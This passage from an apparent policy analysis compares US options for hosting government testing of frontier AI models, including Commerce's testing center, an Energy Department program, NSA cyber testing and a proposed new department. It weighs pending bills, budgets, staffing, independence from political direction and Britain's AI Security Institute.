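He and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much larger plan on 4 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would establish the center in Commerce for three years without specifying NIST, so a secretary could put it elsewhere in the department. The center's own tests would remain voluntary, but it would license private auditors. Large developers would have to hire one and give it sufficient access to company materials, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The auditors would report to the center, which could refer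 violations to the Attorney General.

The draft's confidentiality clause may conflict with that last power. It bars any government from regulating a company's related activities using information that the company shares with the center. A developer could argue that this covers audit reports too, and the section on the center does not explain which rule would prevail.

The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass because of opposition in industry and Congress. H.R. 9363 does not override state laws, which probably made a unanimous vote easier. The larger draft does not appear to have become a formal bill under its own name. Trahan might advance her revised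 FRONTIER Act without Obernolte.

In the Senate, Maria Cantwell and three colleagues from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February. It would also write the center into law and have NIST develop teams that attack and defend AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but there is no sign that it has voted on this one. Cantwell is in line to chair that committee in January, which may improve the bill's prospects.

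The White House might accept a center with a narrower role than these sponsors want. Michael Kratsios of the White House science office told the January hearing that writing the center into law was important to the administration's AI agenda, but he wanted it to focus on standards. The administration could support such a law and still give the testing of unreleased models to someone else.

### Mandatory tests at the Energy Department

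The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would make testing compulsory for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program of classified tests. Developers would have to hand over a system's code, training data and weights on request.

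A developer that did not take part could not release its system, even as open source, and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. By comparison, the maximum fine for ignoring a BIS survey under the Defense Production Act is $10,000.

But the bill does not require a system to pass the tests. A developer that gave the department everything it requested could release a model that had done very badly, because the ban applies only to developers that don't participate. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Congress could then decide whether to require licenses. The senators also asked the department to develop options for nationalizing AI development, in case "artificial superintelligence" seemed likely to arise.

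Hawley argued that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). The Energy Department is a reasonable choice to gather the missing evidence on weapons, since its laboratories already hold the relevant secrets. Its expertise is less obvious in some of the bill's other subjects, such as damage to civil liberties and labor markets.

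The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill tracker, listed no further action as of June 2026, and no later action is apparent. If the senators reintroduce the bill in 2027, it will probably go to the same committee, whose likely chair is the sponsor of a competing bill.

### Leaving cyber tests with the NSA

Cyber testing can stay at the NSA without a new law because Executive Order 14409 remains in force. The order is the only one of these options already in operation, and the easiest for a future president to reverse.

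Congress could confirm or change the arrangement through the annual defense authorization act, but it had not finished the act by 1 December. The House had passed its version, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still called the act's future uncertain on 17 November.

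The AI measures that Lau and colleagues described in the negotiations concerned chip exports, not the center. The House version would also extend the 2015 law on sharing cyber information through 2035; otherwise, the law will expire on 11 December. An extension could make companies more willing to share what they know about attacks, because the law gives them some protection from lawsuits, but it would not decide who tests models.

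### A new department

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence on 23 September (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle. Developers would have to pause advanced work until it had a review process, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also permanently ban systems that exceed human abilities in most domains. Individuals who break the bill's rules would face up to 20 years in prison.

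No committee appears to have acted on the bill. It is also a poor measure of support for a new testing agency, because a member of Congress could want the agency without the ban.

A cabinet department would not be independent, because the President can dismiss its secretary at any time. Congress could instead create a commission whose members serve fixed terms, as it did for nuclear power, but fixed terms offer limited protection. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission and one member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before their terms ended.

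### Money and staff

The Associated Press reported in November that the center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the same figure as a ceiling, reporting that Congress had appropriated "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026. Fiscal 2027 began under a stopgap law, which normally continues the previous year's funding.

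The British institute has put its budget at about £66 million a year. That is roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, or between eight and nine times the center's budget.

The center does not appear to publish a count of its staff, but its budget allows a rough estimate. If an employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. The number could be higher if NIST or other agencies lend people. The British institute has reported having more than 100 technical staff.

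Salaries are another problem. H.R. 9363 would let Commerce pay up to 15 experts as much as the Vice President earns, a little under $300,000. Frontier companies can still offer far more. Paying all 15 the maximum would cost about $4.5 million, nearly half the current budget. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear.

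He also withdrew an amendment to raise the bill's funding from $20 million a year, which he considered "insufficient" for the center's duties, to $100 million. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported an increase, and his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* suggested that the center might need more than the amendments offered. The center's budget would be less than a quarter of the British institute's at $20 million and somewhat larger than the institute's at $100 million.

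These authorizations permit spending but do not provide money. Congress could authorize $100 million and then appropriate $10 million again. The Great American draft would reduce this risk by letting the center charge fees to large developers and auditors and spend the money without a further vote. Fees would make the center's income steadier, but the center would then depend partly on the companies it tests. The draft limits this problem by capping the fees at the center's costs and requiring the center to set them by rule rather than negotiate them with a company.

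The alternatives have funding problems too. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the Energy Department no new funds. The Congressional Research Service noted that Trump's order also relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for building the tests. Both alternative hosts have much larger budgets than NIST, but testing would have to compete with weapons programs or intelligence work for money.

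### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a civilian department can host this work and still get help from intelligence agencies. The institute is run by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ. It publishes results but withholds dangerous details, as it did with its biology findings in 2024.

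It does this without the power to compel developers. Companies have voluntarily given it unreleased models, and its larger staff lets it build its own tests, such as the simulated company network it used on Kimi K3. This supports the case for giving the American center more money before giving it more authority.

The institute's freedom to publish would be harder to copy. Most leading developers are American, so a bad result from the institute rarely hurts a British company, although Google DeepMind is based in London. A critical US government report could cost an American company business that the Commerce Department is supposed to promote. Developers may also be more open with British testers because Britain has less power over their exports.

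Britain's cyber defenders also have a public role inside its signals-intelligence agency and regularly publish advice to businesses. In the United States, CISA does most of that public work while much of the technical knowledge stays at the NSA, so an American center has to coordinate with both.

A civilian host has not kept politics out either. British ministers changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 and narrowed its focus, a few months before Lutnick did much the same to the American one. The institute also depends on decisions in Washington, and the June export-control order cut off its access to Anthropic's new models.

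### The hosts compared

The table compares the four hosts as they stood in December 2026, or as the bills would create them.

| Criterion | Commerce's center | Energy Department | NSA | New department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Few, but experienced with unreleased models | Weapons and computing specialists in the national laboratories | Cyber specialists | Would have to recruit or borrow them |
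| Clearances and secure facilities | Depends heavily on partner agencies | Strong, especially for nuclear work | Strong, especially for cyber work | Would have to build them |
| Money | $10 million a year | Large budget, none of it added by the bill | Large secret budget, nothing added by the order | Nothing until Congress provides it |
| Power to compel | None | Fines of at least $1 million a day under the bill | None under the order | Criminal penalties under the bill |
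| Companies' willingness to share | Agreements with five leading developers | Compulsory, so willingness matters less | Companies at the August meeting agreed to the framework, but no completed review is public | Unknown |
| Freedom to publish | Legally free, but regular assessments stopped after July | Limited, since the bill calls for classified tests | Very limited | Depends on the law |
| Protection from political direction | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak for a department, somewhat better for a commission |

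The last row matters because moving the work to another agency would not solve the problem critics of the center complain about most. Officials who can tell NIST to stop publishing can tell the Energy Department the same thing. Whichever agency Congress chose, it would have to write protection against such orders into law.

H.R. 9363 would give the center a little independence. Its director would have a seat in White House meetings on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. The center would normally follow NIST's internal review process for publications, and Commerce would report to Congress each year on the center's budget and staffing gaps. But the Secretary would still choose the director, who would have no fixed term, so the White House could force out a director as it did Collin Burns. The bill would also allow, but not require, the director to publish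 evaluations. Congress could instead require publication by a deadline and let the director withhold dangerous details, with a written explanation to the committees for anything withheld.

### The case for Commerce

The strongest argument for keeping testing at Commerce is that developers have already trusted its testers with unreleased models. Another agency would have to earn that trust while companies were releasing models every few months. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give Commerce's testing center more money and support, the Associated Press reported.

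Opponents can answer that companies may like the center because it cannot delay a release or reveal a bad result. They can also point to the June order, which showed that cooperating with NIST does not protect a developer from BIS. The first objection is hard to dismiss, since the public cannot see whether any test has made a developer change its plans. H.R. 9363 would partly address the second by limiting how shared information can be used.

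Commerce can also test one model for cyber, biological and chemical dangers together, while the NSA's skills are mostly in cyber. The same model might plan a laboratory procedure and break into the supplier's ordering system, and two agencies testing separately could each miss half of the danger. The center can also turn what it learns into public guidance for companies that will never deal with an intelligence agency.

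### The case against Commerce

Critics of the present arrangement point out that the center has little money and no permanent director, and that it must rely on other agencies for classified information and specialists when testing for the most serious threats. It also cannot examine a company that refuses, so the developers the government most needs to test, those with dangerous models, can opt out.

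Supporters can reply that the first two problems could be fixed without moving anything. Congress could provide more money with one line in an appropriations law, and Lutnick has had the power to choose a permanent director since July. It would be odd to move the work because the administration had neglected the center, since the same administration would run the replacement.

A more serious weakness is that companies can refuse testing. Congress could require developers to submit their models to NIST for testing and leave enforcement to the Attorney General, so that the agency that tests would not also have to punish. The Great American draft uses roughly this division for its private audits. Companies might still be less candid than they are now, because a bad result could have consequences. But they could no longer refuse testing, which seems worth some loss of candor for the few models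 that could help kill many people.

In car safety, a single civilian agency both tests products and regulates them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the Transportation Department, crashes cars, publishes the results and sets binding standards. However, it can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. Unreleased AI models aren't for sale, so testers need either the developer's cooperation or a law that gives them access.

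### Mixed designs

Several designs would keep a civilian agency in charge while other agencies do the classified testing. In the simplest, the center would deal with developers and publish what it could, while the NSA would run the classified cyber tests and the Energy Department would run those for nuclear risks. The TRAINS Taskforce already brings these agencies together, so this design would mostly give their existing cooperation a legal basis and a budget.

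The weakness of relying on partners is that they have their own priorities. The center could ask the NSA for analysts during a crisis and get none. Paying partners could help, but the center has little money. The Great American draft would create shared test facilities run by the Energy Department and NIST, and users would normally have to reimburse the national laboratories. The Secretary of Commerce could waive reimbursement, which would help the center but leave the laboratories to cover the cost.

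The Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research centers check the NSA's evaluations, and it named four candidates: Lincoln Laboratory, a MITRE center, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The computing center has long done research for the NSA, so it would be a poor choice to judge whether the agency had set its threshold badly. The government could reduce the problem by giving each evaluation to a center that does little work for the agency under review.

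Private auditors would bring more people to the work than any of these agencies is likely to hire soon. Under the Great American draft, however, developers would choose and presumably pay their own auditors. According to Trahan's summary, the auditors would also be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, which would remove one reason to be careful. The center could revoke a license for a serious lack of independence or for obsolete methods. To use that power well, it would need enough skilled staff to recognize a bad audit, so the government would still need a capable tester of its own.

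Any mixed design also needs a rule on sharing results, to replace the 30-day rule that ended with President Biden's 2024 memorandum. H.R. 9363 would require the center's director to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security Departments and the intelligence agencies, but it would not require any of them to tell the director what their own tests found.
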